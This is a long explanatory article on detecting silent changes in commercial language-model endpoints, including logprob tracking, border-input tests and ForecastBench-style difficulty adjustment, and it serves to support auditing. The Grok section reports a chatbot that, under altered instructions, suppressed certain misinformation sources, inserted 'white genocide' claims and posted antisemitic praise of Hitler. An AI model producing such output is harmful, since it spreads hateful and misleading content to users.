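| 2 October | .014 | .040 |

The same change in the answers produces a large fall on 3 September, a large rise on 2 October, and almost nothing in the middle of the study. A flat line in mid-September is therefore poor evidence that a model was stable. Comparing every answer with those from the first week would avoid this problem, because the distance would rise from 0 to .10 whatever the date of the change.

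### Three steps and one known cause

The offline models showed steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October step has a known cause. Between 2 and 3 October, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from the model's May version to its August version, and the step appeared only in GPT-4o. A later passage in the paper contradicts this by listing the October step among those missing from the offline GPT-4o.

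The 3 September step appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was clear in questions that asked for predictions and much weaker in questions about how elections work. The changes in wording were small. Before 3 September, when asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to reply that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it tended to apologise before declining.

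On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted on questions that may depend on events but not on the others, even though the model was offline. The next day, when asked how people on different incomes would vote, it still declined to predict but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican. Cen and colleagues found no clear reason for either September shift, but suggest that developers may have changed their safeguards in response to the campaign.

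### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The offline models' answers also varied irregularly from day to day, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's varied the most. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so each model should always have chosen the most likely next token. They could not identify the cause of the variation.

Part of it probably came from the providers' servers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The company explains that a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers (tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism*, 2026, summarises this explanation). Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that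 difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers.

If server load affects answers, the time of day may matter too. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no lasting trend in its scores, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance. Together, the cycles moved the average score by 14% of the scale from trough to peak. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times in ways that lower quality. They tested only one model on one problem and did not observe the servers, but an auditor can easily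 guard against such cycles by running every round at the same hour and comparing results from the same day of the week.

### The step on 3 September

The 3 September step may have come from the auditors' own software, since it appeared on the same day in models from two competing companies. At least two of the Claude models were also pinned, meaning that the researchers had requested a dated version with fixed weights. An update by OpenAI could explain the step in the GPT models but not in Claude.

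A footnote in the paper also gives 3 September as the date the researchers switched from one Perplexity model to another. That switch could not have affected Claude or GPT, but it shows the researchers were changing their setup around then. If they also edited the system prompt or updated the program that sent the questions, models from several companies could have shifted together.

The searching versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show the step. The researchers ran these through different software from the offline versions, so a change in the offline software would not have affected them, while a change in the models should have affected both the searching and offline versions.

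Cen and colleagues do not propose that the auditors caused the step; it is inferred here from these facts. One piece of evidence against it is that Gemini 1.0 Pro ran through the same offline software and showed no step, although its answers varied so much that a small one might not have been visible. The searching versions may have lacked the step only because their answers were cut short, which is how Cen and colleagues explain such anomalies. Anthropic and OpenAI could also both have changed the filters around their models that day, even with the weights pinned. A single change by the auditors is still the simpler explanation, and they could test it by checking their records for changes to the prompts and code.

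The September steps also make another of the study's results harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues asked the models which candidate was the most honest, the most divisive and so on, and compared the answers before and after 5 August, the day the Democrats nominated Kamala Harris. Joe Biden's scores fell on almost every trait. But eight of the 11 models in the comparison were offline and could not have received news of the nomination, and all three steps fall in the later period. Cen and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show what the nomination caused.

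Comparisons between wordings on the same day are safer, because a step normally affects both. Every model's answers changed with the user's stated identity. The changes were largest in Gemini 1.0 Pro and generally smallest in GPT-4. GPT-4o reacted most strongly to "I am a Republican" and "I am a Democrat".

The exit-poll questions also let an auditor compare answers from the same day. Many models refused to predict a winner, so the researchers asked them how all voters, and each candidate's voters, would answer a poll question. Suppose a model predicts that crime will be the top issue for 60% of Trump voters, 20% of Harris voters and 44% of voters overall. Its answers imply that Trump will get 60% of the vote, since .6 × 60 + .4 × 20 = 44. GPT-4o's implied winner tended to be Harris when the question was about issues such as education, and Trump when it was about how well the government was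 working. An auditor who followed only one of these questions could have mistaken an effect of the question for GPT-4o's forecast.

### False signals from the auditor's side

A more recent audit may have found a similar case. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests current models on about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and solving ciphers, and a full run costs less than $50. In a July 2026 trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached almost 75% on 26 July and dropped the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model, and the researchers suggest that this may explain the drop. But OpenAI's update can't explain why Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, also fell on 27 July, below two models it had beaten the day before. Both falls may be chance, or something in the test may have changed for every model.

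The main results, from August, need similar caution. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, a gap of about one task, so ordinary variation between answers could easily reverse their order. Their order did change from day to day, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take such changes as a sign that models may get better and worse after release.

A change in settings can also produce a false signal. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan trained a small open model on harmful medical advice and then tested it with its step-by-step reasoning on and off. Its answers looked normal with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An auditor who turned reasoning off between two rounds could therefore report a sudden change when the model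 was the same.

The null test in Kaplan's method would help here. The auditor samples the same model twice and confirms that the difference is close to zero. Before changing any software, an auditor can similarly run the old and new versions side by side for a few days. Any difference between their results on the same day comes from the software or from chance.

### What repeated questions gain and lose

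Repeated questions let an auditor pair a model's answers across rounds, so smaller changes become detectable. The noise that remains comes from the model's own inconsistency. Kaplan reports that the 2024 version of Chen and colleagues' study found the same model version disagreeing with itself on 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in another. If every such disagreement turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the smallest difference between two rounds that is significant at the 5% level is

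*1.96 × √(share of answers that change / number of questions)*

With 150 questions, this is 2.7 points for 2.8% and 4.2 points for 7.0%. The BBC test had new questions each day, so the difference between two days had to be larger, at 6.8 points for a model with 90% accuracy.

An auditor can also see which answers changed, even if the average hides those changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, measures drift as the share of requests that two successive versions handle differently, such as when one answers and the other refuses. If a model refuses 10% of requests before an update and a completely different 10% afterwards, its refusal rate stays the same but its drift is 20%. This measure misses changes in the content of answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness too.

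The main drawback of repeating the same questions is that they become outdated. Biden left the race two days before the near-daily queries began. The researchers added questions about Harris but kept those about Biden to keep the series complete, so for almost four months they asked how the public would vote on a candidate who was no longer running. Some questions also change meaning even when their wording stays the same. "Are there any recent stories about Joe Biden?" has a different correct answer each week, so current news still affects how a model with search answers a repeated question.

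A fixed list also covers only the subjects its writers thought of. If a provider changed how its model discussed a dispute that began in October, questions written in July could miss the change. The list can also end up in training data, as a saved news batch can. Cen and colleagues have published all their questions and answers, which lets others check the September steps but makes the list less useful for testing new models. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues keep theirs private for this reason.

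*RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. If a model's answers changed on the permanent set, the auditor would know that the news mix was not responsible, and could use the fresh set to see whether the change extended to current stories. If they changed only on the fresh set, the auditor would first suspect the news, though the model might also have changed in a way the old questions did not cover. Neither set can rule out a fault in the auditor's software, since both run through it. To check for such a fault, the auditor needs a model known not to have changed or a direct test of what the endpoint is serving.

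## Logprob tracking: checking whether the served model changed

An auditor can test an endpoint without using news by sending it the same short prompts on a schedule and looking for a lasting change in the output. If the output shifts in the week that a news score jumps, a model change becomes a likely explanation. If it doesn't, the auditor has more reason to examine that week's stories. Such a record might also have shown whether the models or the auditors' software caused the unexplained steps of 2024.

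Providers' own announcements are too patchy to replace such a test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document how behaviour changed in each version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. Seven of the nine also run a comparable consumer chatbot, but none of the seven discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

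### One letter in, one token out

Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of that probability, so the logprob is −0.69 for a probability of 0.50 and −1.39 for 0.25. Some endpoints return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates along with the chosen token.

Logprobs can reveal changes in a model that don't appear in its text. If the probability of "Hello" falls from 61% to 55%, a model at temperature zero still writes "Hello", but the logprob falls from about −0.50 to −0.60.

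Logprobs fluctuate with server load and hardware even when the model stays the same, so a difference between today's logprobs and yesterday's doesn't prove that the model changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) deals with this fluctuation by averaging.

1. The auditor sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with its logprobs.
2. The auditor repeats this several times in each of two periods.
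3. If a candidate token is missing from one response, a program fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. The program averages each token's logprob within each period and compares the two sets of averages:

*S = average over all tokens of |mean logprob in period 1 − mean logprob in period 2|*

Here is an invented example with two tokens and three responses a day.

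| Response | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | −0.48 | −1.22 |
| Monday 2 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Monday 3 | −0.52 | −1.18 |
| Tuesday 1 | −0.58 | −1.02 |
| Tuesday 2 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Tuesday 3 | −0.62 | −0.98 |

The averages for "Hello" are −0.50 and −0.60, and those for "Hi" are −1.20 and −1.00, so *S* = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a figure at least that large. The program pools the six responses, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and calculates *S* for each split. The *p*-value is the share of splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one. There are 20 possible splits, and only the real one and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.15, so *p* = 2/20 = .10. With three responses a day, the result can therefore never be significant at the 5% level, however much the model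 has changed. With ten responses in each period, there are 184,756 possible splits, and *p* can fall to about .00001. In practice, the program tries a random sample of them.

### Finding small changes in open models

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, 290 in all. They gave some versions further training on 1 to 512 real conversations, and changed others by deleting weights or adding random noise to the weights. They mixed the test prompts with other traffic to imitate a busy server.

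They compared logprob tracking with two other methods. One was a small benchmark of 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The other was model equality testing, which Irena Gao and colleagues published in 2025. It collects longer answers to a set of prompts, 25 in this comparison, and checks whether answers from different periods differ more than answers from the same period.

The detection score is the AUC, the probability that a test of an altered model gives a higher result than a test of an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

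| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | .915 | .864–.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | .878 | .802–.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | .670 | .612–.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking may be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but the intervals overlap, so this is uncertain. It is over 2,000 times cheaper, and it was better at finding small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, logprob tracking reliably detected the loss of about one in 1,000. The algebra questions reliably detected a change only when one in 16 weights was deleted, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

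The $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The laboratory test compared ten responses with ten others, so an auditor on that budget would need ten hours to collect a full new sample. Sending ten requests every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year. The five models tested had at most 8 billion weights, and nobody outside the providers can run the same experiment on a leading commercial model.

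### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Over a combined 42.8 years of tracking, that is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or one about every 14 months.

The rate of changes differed greatly between providers. Fireworks had nine in 4.1 years of combined tracking, and OpenAI had none in 6.9 years. At the average rate, OpenAI would have had about six, so its result is unlikely to be luck. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. The company hosting such a model can compress it, replace it or alter the software around it, even though users might expect stability because the weights are public.

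The researchers raised these alarms using a stricter rule instead of the permutation test. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 is large, since moving a logprob by 1 changes the probability by a factor of 2.7. The count of 37 therefore probably leaves out many smaller changes, and the laboratory AUC doesn't describe this rule's accuracy. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so they may be double counts.

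No provider confirmed a specific change. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### B3IT: prompts on the edge between two answers

Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. For the other 77%, an auditor needs a method that works from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

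A border input is a prompt on which two or more tokens are almost tied for first place. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model can decide the tie. If one of two tokens leads the other by *d* in the model's raw scores, and *T* is the temperature, then

*probability of the leading token = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))*

Suppose an update moves *d* from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a handful of answers is enough to detect. If one token is clearly the most likely, the model gives that token both before and after the update, so the test can't detect the update.

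Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations on the server make near-ties produce different answers when the same prompt is repeated. To find near-ties, a program sends each of many one-token prompts three times at temperature zero and keeps the prompts that get more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check takes three new answers per prompt, or 15 requests.

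The program compares each token's share of the reference answers with its share of the new ones. If the reference answers were half "A" and half "B" and the new ones are all "A", the distance is .5. This result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give three identical answers a quarter of the time. If the prompts behave independently, the chance of this happening on all five is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

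B3IT reached an AUC of .90 on altered versions of nine open models. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, reached .61 at the same cost and .88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens. They excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the figure may not hold for the expensive models that news auditors often test. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight changed for at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion weights.

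That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the difference is not evidence that providers now change models more often.

### When an alarm matters to an audit

These methods detect changes in output, whatever the cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares 800 short answers every few hours. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. One logprob alarm, at the provider Chutes, probably came from a change in how the software labelled tokens, since the tokens' names changed but their probabilities did not.

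Even a real update to the weights may not affect the behaviour under audit. Training a model on a single extra conversation can trigger an alarm, but is unlikely to alter how the model presents immigration news to different readers. To find out whether the audited behaviour changed on the date of an alarm, the auditor has to compare answers to the same questions asked before and after that date.

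Some endpoints trigger alarms so often that the alarm dates don't help. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change in nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model hosted by DeepInfra, but none at the endpoint run by Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

Detecting no change is also limited evidence, because logprob tracking and B3IT check only the start of an answer. A provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token. It could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and store a standard response, although Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if it were caught would outweigh the benefit. Some providers make short tests harder to run. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which raises the cost of each test.

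When a current model doesn't provide logprobs, an auditor can compare its endpoint with a trusted one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask both endpoints to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to pick different items. They tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A check took 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. Changing the system prompt could trigger an alarm even if the model hadn't changed, and they warn that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from added search or tools.

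The test prompt's route to the model also matters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API lacks. The letter "x" contains nothing for a filter to block or a search tool to look up, so either could change without affecting the result. A prompt sent to an API also bypasses the consumer chatbot's system prompt.

### Grok on X

In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok changed its behaviour on the social network X three times, and xAI blamed Grok's instructions each time. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that users found in February that Grok had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the line and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

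In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said that an unauthorised change was made on 14 May to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X".

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

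If xAI's explanations are right, a logprob test of the model through xAI's API would have detected no change in any of the three cases. The field test by Chauvin and colleagues detected one change at xAI, but it was in Grok 4, which Musk introduced on 9 July, after the antisemitic posts.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, which helps auditors but may not account for every change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or another hidden control. If the API served the same weights as X, logprob tracking could have helped to check the first possibility.

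To detect changes like these, an auditor has to question Grok often, and on X itself. A daily round at 6 p.m. Pacific time would have missed the whole July episode, which by xAI's account ended around 3 p.m. the next day. The choice of questions also matters, because almost any question could have exposed the May change, but the February one affected answers about who spreads misinformation. The July instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so an auditor who tagged Grok only under polite posts might have seen nothing wrong.

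## ForecastBench and a worked audit: separating changed models from changed news

An auditor can use an endpoint test to find when a model changed, but not to find how much of a jump in a news score came from that week's stories. ForecastBench, a test of how well language models predict events, has a similar problem because it must rank models that answer different sets of questions. A news auditor can borrow much of its method.

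### Comparing models that answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, puts 500 yes-or-no questions to the models every two weeks. Half are market questions from forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as share prices. The models answer with probabilities, and each answer gets a Brier score:

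*Brier score = (probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model that gives an event an 80% chance scores (.8 − 1)² = .04 if it happens and .8² = .64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores .25.

Models join ForecastBench at different times, so they answer different rounds. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) explains that raw Brier scores then don't rank them fairly. In this invented example, only Model B answered both rounds.

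| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | .15 | .12 | – |
| Round 2 | – | .18 | .16 |
| Raw average | .15 | .15 | .16 |
| Adjusted for difficulty | .18 | .15 | .13 |

Model C has the worst raw average. But Model B did .06 worse in round 2 than in round 1, which suggests round 2 was harder. Model C beat Model B by .02 in round 2, and Model B beat Model A by .03 in round 1, so Model C comes out .05 ahead of Model A.

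With hundreds of questions, a program does the same thing by fitting an equation:

*score of model i on question j = μ + αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ*

Here *μ* is the overall average, *αᵢ* is how far model *i* tends to be above or below it, *γⱼ* is the difficulty of question *j*, and *εᵢⱼ* is whatever the other terms don't explain. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed-effects model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one way to fit it. The program alternates between estimating each question's difficulty with the model effects held fixed and estimating each model's effect with the difficulties held fixed, until the estimates stop changing.

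The method requires a model that is tested in both rounds and stays the same between them. If Model B had missed round 2, an auditor would be unable to tell from the scores whether Model C was a strong model in a hard round or a weak model in an easy one. If Model B's provider had updated it between rounds, the .06 might reflect a decline in Model B.

ForecastBench has had to compare some forecasters through long chains of overlapping questions. In the 2025 results, GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, with an adjusted score of .101 against their .081. The superforecasters had taken part in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so they shared no questions. The comparison depended entirely on models in between, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers confidence in the ranking. According to the pseudonymous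 analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, FRI reported in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the test.

For market questions on its main leaderboard, FRI measures difficulty more simply, as the Brier score of the market price. Since every market question has a price, FRI can use the market as a common reference to compare any two models, even if they have no questions in common.

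### The adjusted score and the Brier Index

Once FRI has an estimate of each question's difficulty, it calculates

*adjusted score = raw score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty*

and averages the result over a model's questions. The subtraction gives less credit for easy questions and smaller penalties for hard ones. Adding the average difficulty puts the result back on the scale of an ordinary Brier score.

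The superforecasters had a raw score of .0830 on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, and the market price scored .1003 on the same questions. The difference is −.0173, so the superforecasters did better than the market. Adding the average difficulty at that point, .0769, gives an adjusted score of .0596.

In March 2026 FRI made a new measure, the Brier Index, its main published score:

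*Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)*

On the index, a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100. The superforecasters' score of .0596 becomes 75.6. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first said in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) that the index always rewards honest probabilities, then corrected this. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected index by answering 100%. The incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears over many questions, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds.

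Dominus found a problem that matters more for tracking results over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. The difference between their score and the average difficulty hadn't changed either, at −.0173. But the average difficulty had risen by 37%, from about .056 to .077, as more questions resolved, and the formula adds that average to everyone's score. A chart of one model's published index would therefore show a decline even if its forecasts hadn't changed, though the order of models on a given day isn't affected. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the average difficulty at the start, or by tracking only the difference.

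Murphy's results show how unadjusted scores can mislead. He tested a forecasting agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two rounds of ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. It scored 71.9 on the first and 74.9 on the second, for a combined 73.3. xAI's Grok 4.20 answered only the first round and scored 70.5. Grok was 2.8 points behind on overall scores but 1.4 points behind on the round both answered, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

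Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid the problem by asking every model the same 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with search limited to material published before then. The drawback is that the questions are no longer a valid test once models have trained on later news.

### How much of a score comes from the question

Fitting the equation also shows where differences in scores come from. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models background briefings on 40 questions from the forecasting site Manifold and scored their predictions. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, while differences between models accounted for 0.5%.

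These shares are rough because they come from only seven models and 40 questions, and Jenkins and Cardei warn that the model share is especially hard to estimate. The models were also all fairly strong and had the same briefings, so a panel that included much weaker models would probably have a larger model share. On two other sets of 40 questions, with briefings prepared differently, the question accounted for 77% and 61% of the variance, and the model for 3.2% and 7.5%. Murphy had a larger sample, with 12 versions of his agent making five attempts at each of 400 questions. He attributed 62.2% of the variance to the question, 2.7% to the version and 35.1% to everything else, including random differences between attempts.

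These shares describe single answers. Averaging over a batch partly cancels the differences between questions but leaves the difference between models unchanged. With 150 unrelated questions, the question share falls from 85.2% to 85.2/150 = 0.57%, compared with 0.5% for the model share on the same scale. So even at that batch size, changing the questions could move a score about as much as switching between two of these seven models.

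If two models answer the same questions, most of this variation cancels out. Let *Q* be the question share and *R* the share that neither question nor model explains. The variance of the difference between two models' scores is proportional to *Q* + *R* if they answer different questions, and to *R* alone if they answer the same ones. On Jenkins and Cardei's figures, *R* is 14.3 and *Q* + *R* is 99.5, so using shared questions gives the same precision with about a seventh as many. On Murphy's figures, the same precision requires a little over a third as many.

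### Adding a frozen model to a news audit

An auditor can run a reference model, one with frozen weights and settings, on every batch of news. It serves the same purpose as Model B in the ForecastBench example. The invented results below are for an audit that measures how much answers vary between groups of users.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | .050 | .065 | .066 |
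| Reference model | .045 | .060 | .046 |
| Difference | .005 | .005 | .020 |

In batch 2, both models' scores rose by .015. The reference model can't have changed, so the likely cause is the news. In batch 3, the reference model's score fell by .014 as the news returned to something like its earlier mix. The audited model's score should have fallen to about .051, but it stayed at .066, so the audited model probably changed. An auditor who looked only at the first row would investigate batch 2 and ignore batch 3.

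In terms of the three parts of a batch mean, the news mix appears in both scores and drops out when the auditor subtracts one from the other:

*difference = audited model's behaviour − reference model's behaviour + remaining noise*

The reference model's behaviour is constant, so if the news affects both models equally, any lasting change in the difference between them must come from the audited model.

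The safest reference is an open-weight model that the auditor runs on their own hardware, because a company hosting the model could alter it without notice. The reference has to get the same prompts as the audited model on the same day, and the same program has to score both models' answers. It should respond to the news in much the same way as the audited model, but it doesn't have to be a good model.

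However, the models tested in Daily Oracle got worse at predicting events as the news moved further from their training data. In an audit that scores correctness, a frozen reference model could decline in the same way and make the audited model appear to improve. When the auditor replaces the reference, running the old and new ones together for several batches links the results from before and after the change.

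Another option is to compare each model with the average of all the models under test. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does this for forecasts by subtracting the average Brier score on each question. This requires nothing extra and works well for comparing models within a batch. It's less suitable for tracking them over time, because a model that stays the same will seem to get worse if the others improve.

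For factual predictions, the reference can be a group of people. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to estimate US economic figures before their release and scored them against a survey of professional economists. A score of zero meant that a model did as well as the survey, so a month of surprising figures made the task harder for both the models and the economists.

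### When the news affects two models differently

Subtraction fails if a kind of story affects one model's score more than the other's. Suppose immigration stories raise the audited model's score by .040 and the reference's by .010. The next table shows what happens if the share of immigration stories rises from 10% to 60% while neither model changes.

| | Other stories | Immigration stories | Batch with 10% immigration | Batch with 60% immigration |
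|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | .045 | .085 | .049 | .069 |
| Reference model | .040 | .050 | .041 | .046 |
| Difference | .005 | .035 | .008 | .023 |

The difference rises by .015, exactly as it did in batch 3 of the worked audit, but this time the news is responsible.

ForecastBench has a version of this problem. Its adjustment is accurate only if a question that is harder for the market by some amount is harder for every forecaster by the same amount. Dominus estimates that the average forecaster's score worsens by only about two-thirds of that amount. The adjustment therefore subtracts too much on questions that are hard for the market, which makes anyone who answered many of them look better than they should. The effect on the superforecasters happened to be tiny, at .0006, because their mix of questions was well balanced.

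Questions can also differ in how well they separate good forecasters from bad ones, a property called discrimination. Budescu, Lewis and colleagues estimate both discrimination and difficulty in *An IRT forecasting model*. The two-way equation has only one number per question, so it treats a question that everyone finds a bit hard the same way as one that defeats only weak forecasters.

A news auditor can check for unequal effects by calculating the difference separately for each topic. In the table above, the difference is .035 for immigration stories and .005 for other stories in both batches, so neither model has changed. The auditor can then combine the topics using fixed weights. If immigration always counts for 30%, both batches give .3 × .035 + .7 × .005 = .014. This method only works for topics the auditor thought to label, and a rare topic may have too few stories for a reliable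 score.

It also helps to use several reference models. If the scores of three frozen models from different developers all rise by about .015 in batch 2, a peculiarity of one model is unlikely to explain the rise. Averaging the scores smooths out the models' individual reactions. Because the reference models can't change, the gaps between them show how much movement new questions alone can produce. If the gap between two frozen models typically moves by .006 from batch to batch, a movement of .006 between the audited model and a reference is normal, while .015 deserves attention.

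Questions repeated across batches provide a check that doesn't depend on each week's topics. If the audited model's answers to them also changed between batches 2 and 3, a change in the model is a much more likely explanation than a burst of immigration news.

### Detecting smaller changes

A reference model can also shorten the time it takes to detect a change. Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a lasting shift in a model's score, using a test at the 5% level. The number of batches needed before the shift, and again after it, is approximately

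*batches on each side = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / shift)²*

where *σ* is the batch spread, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a shift of .010:

- If the audited model's batch means have a spread of .012, the auditor needs 2 × 7.84 × 1.44 = 22.6, or about 23 batches on each side.
- If the differences from the reference have a spread of .006, the auditor needs 2 × 7.84 × .36 = 5.6, or about six.

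In a weekly audit, that means waiting six weeks after the change instead of more than five months. When the number of batches is small, the formula gives slightly too few because it treats the spread as known. Allowing for uncertainty about the spread adds roughly one batch on each side.

The reference only helps this much if the two models' scores move together closely. If both have a batch spread of *σ* and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the spread of their difference is

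*σ × √(2(1 − ρ))*

Reducing the spread from .012 to .006 requires a correlation of .875. At a correlation of .5, subtracting the reference's movement gives no benefit, and below that it makes the results noisier. The auditor can reduce this risk by subtracting only a fraction of the movement, estimated from earlier batches. In theory the spread is then *σ* × √(1 − *ρ*²), which is never larger than *σ*. At a correlation of .5 it would be .0104 instead of .012, but a poor estimate of the fraction could cancel this small gain.

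*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives an upper limit on the noise in the difference between two forecasters' scores when they answer the same questions. If their probabilities typically differ by *δ*, the difference between their average Brier scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation below *δ*/√*N*. With 100 questions and a typical difference of .1, the limit is .01, so a gap of more than .02 would be hard to attribute to chance.

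### A running total of small excesses

The power calculation assumes that the auditor knows when the change happened and compares the batches before and after it. In practice the auditor gets one new batch at a time and has to decide whether to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses until they become too large to ignore:

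*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − m − k)*

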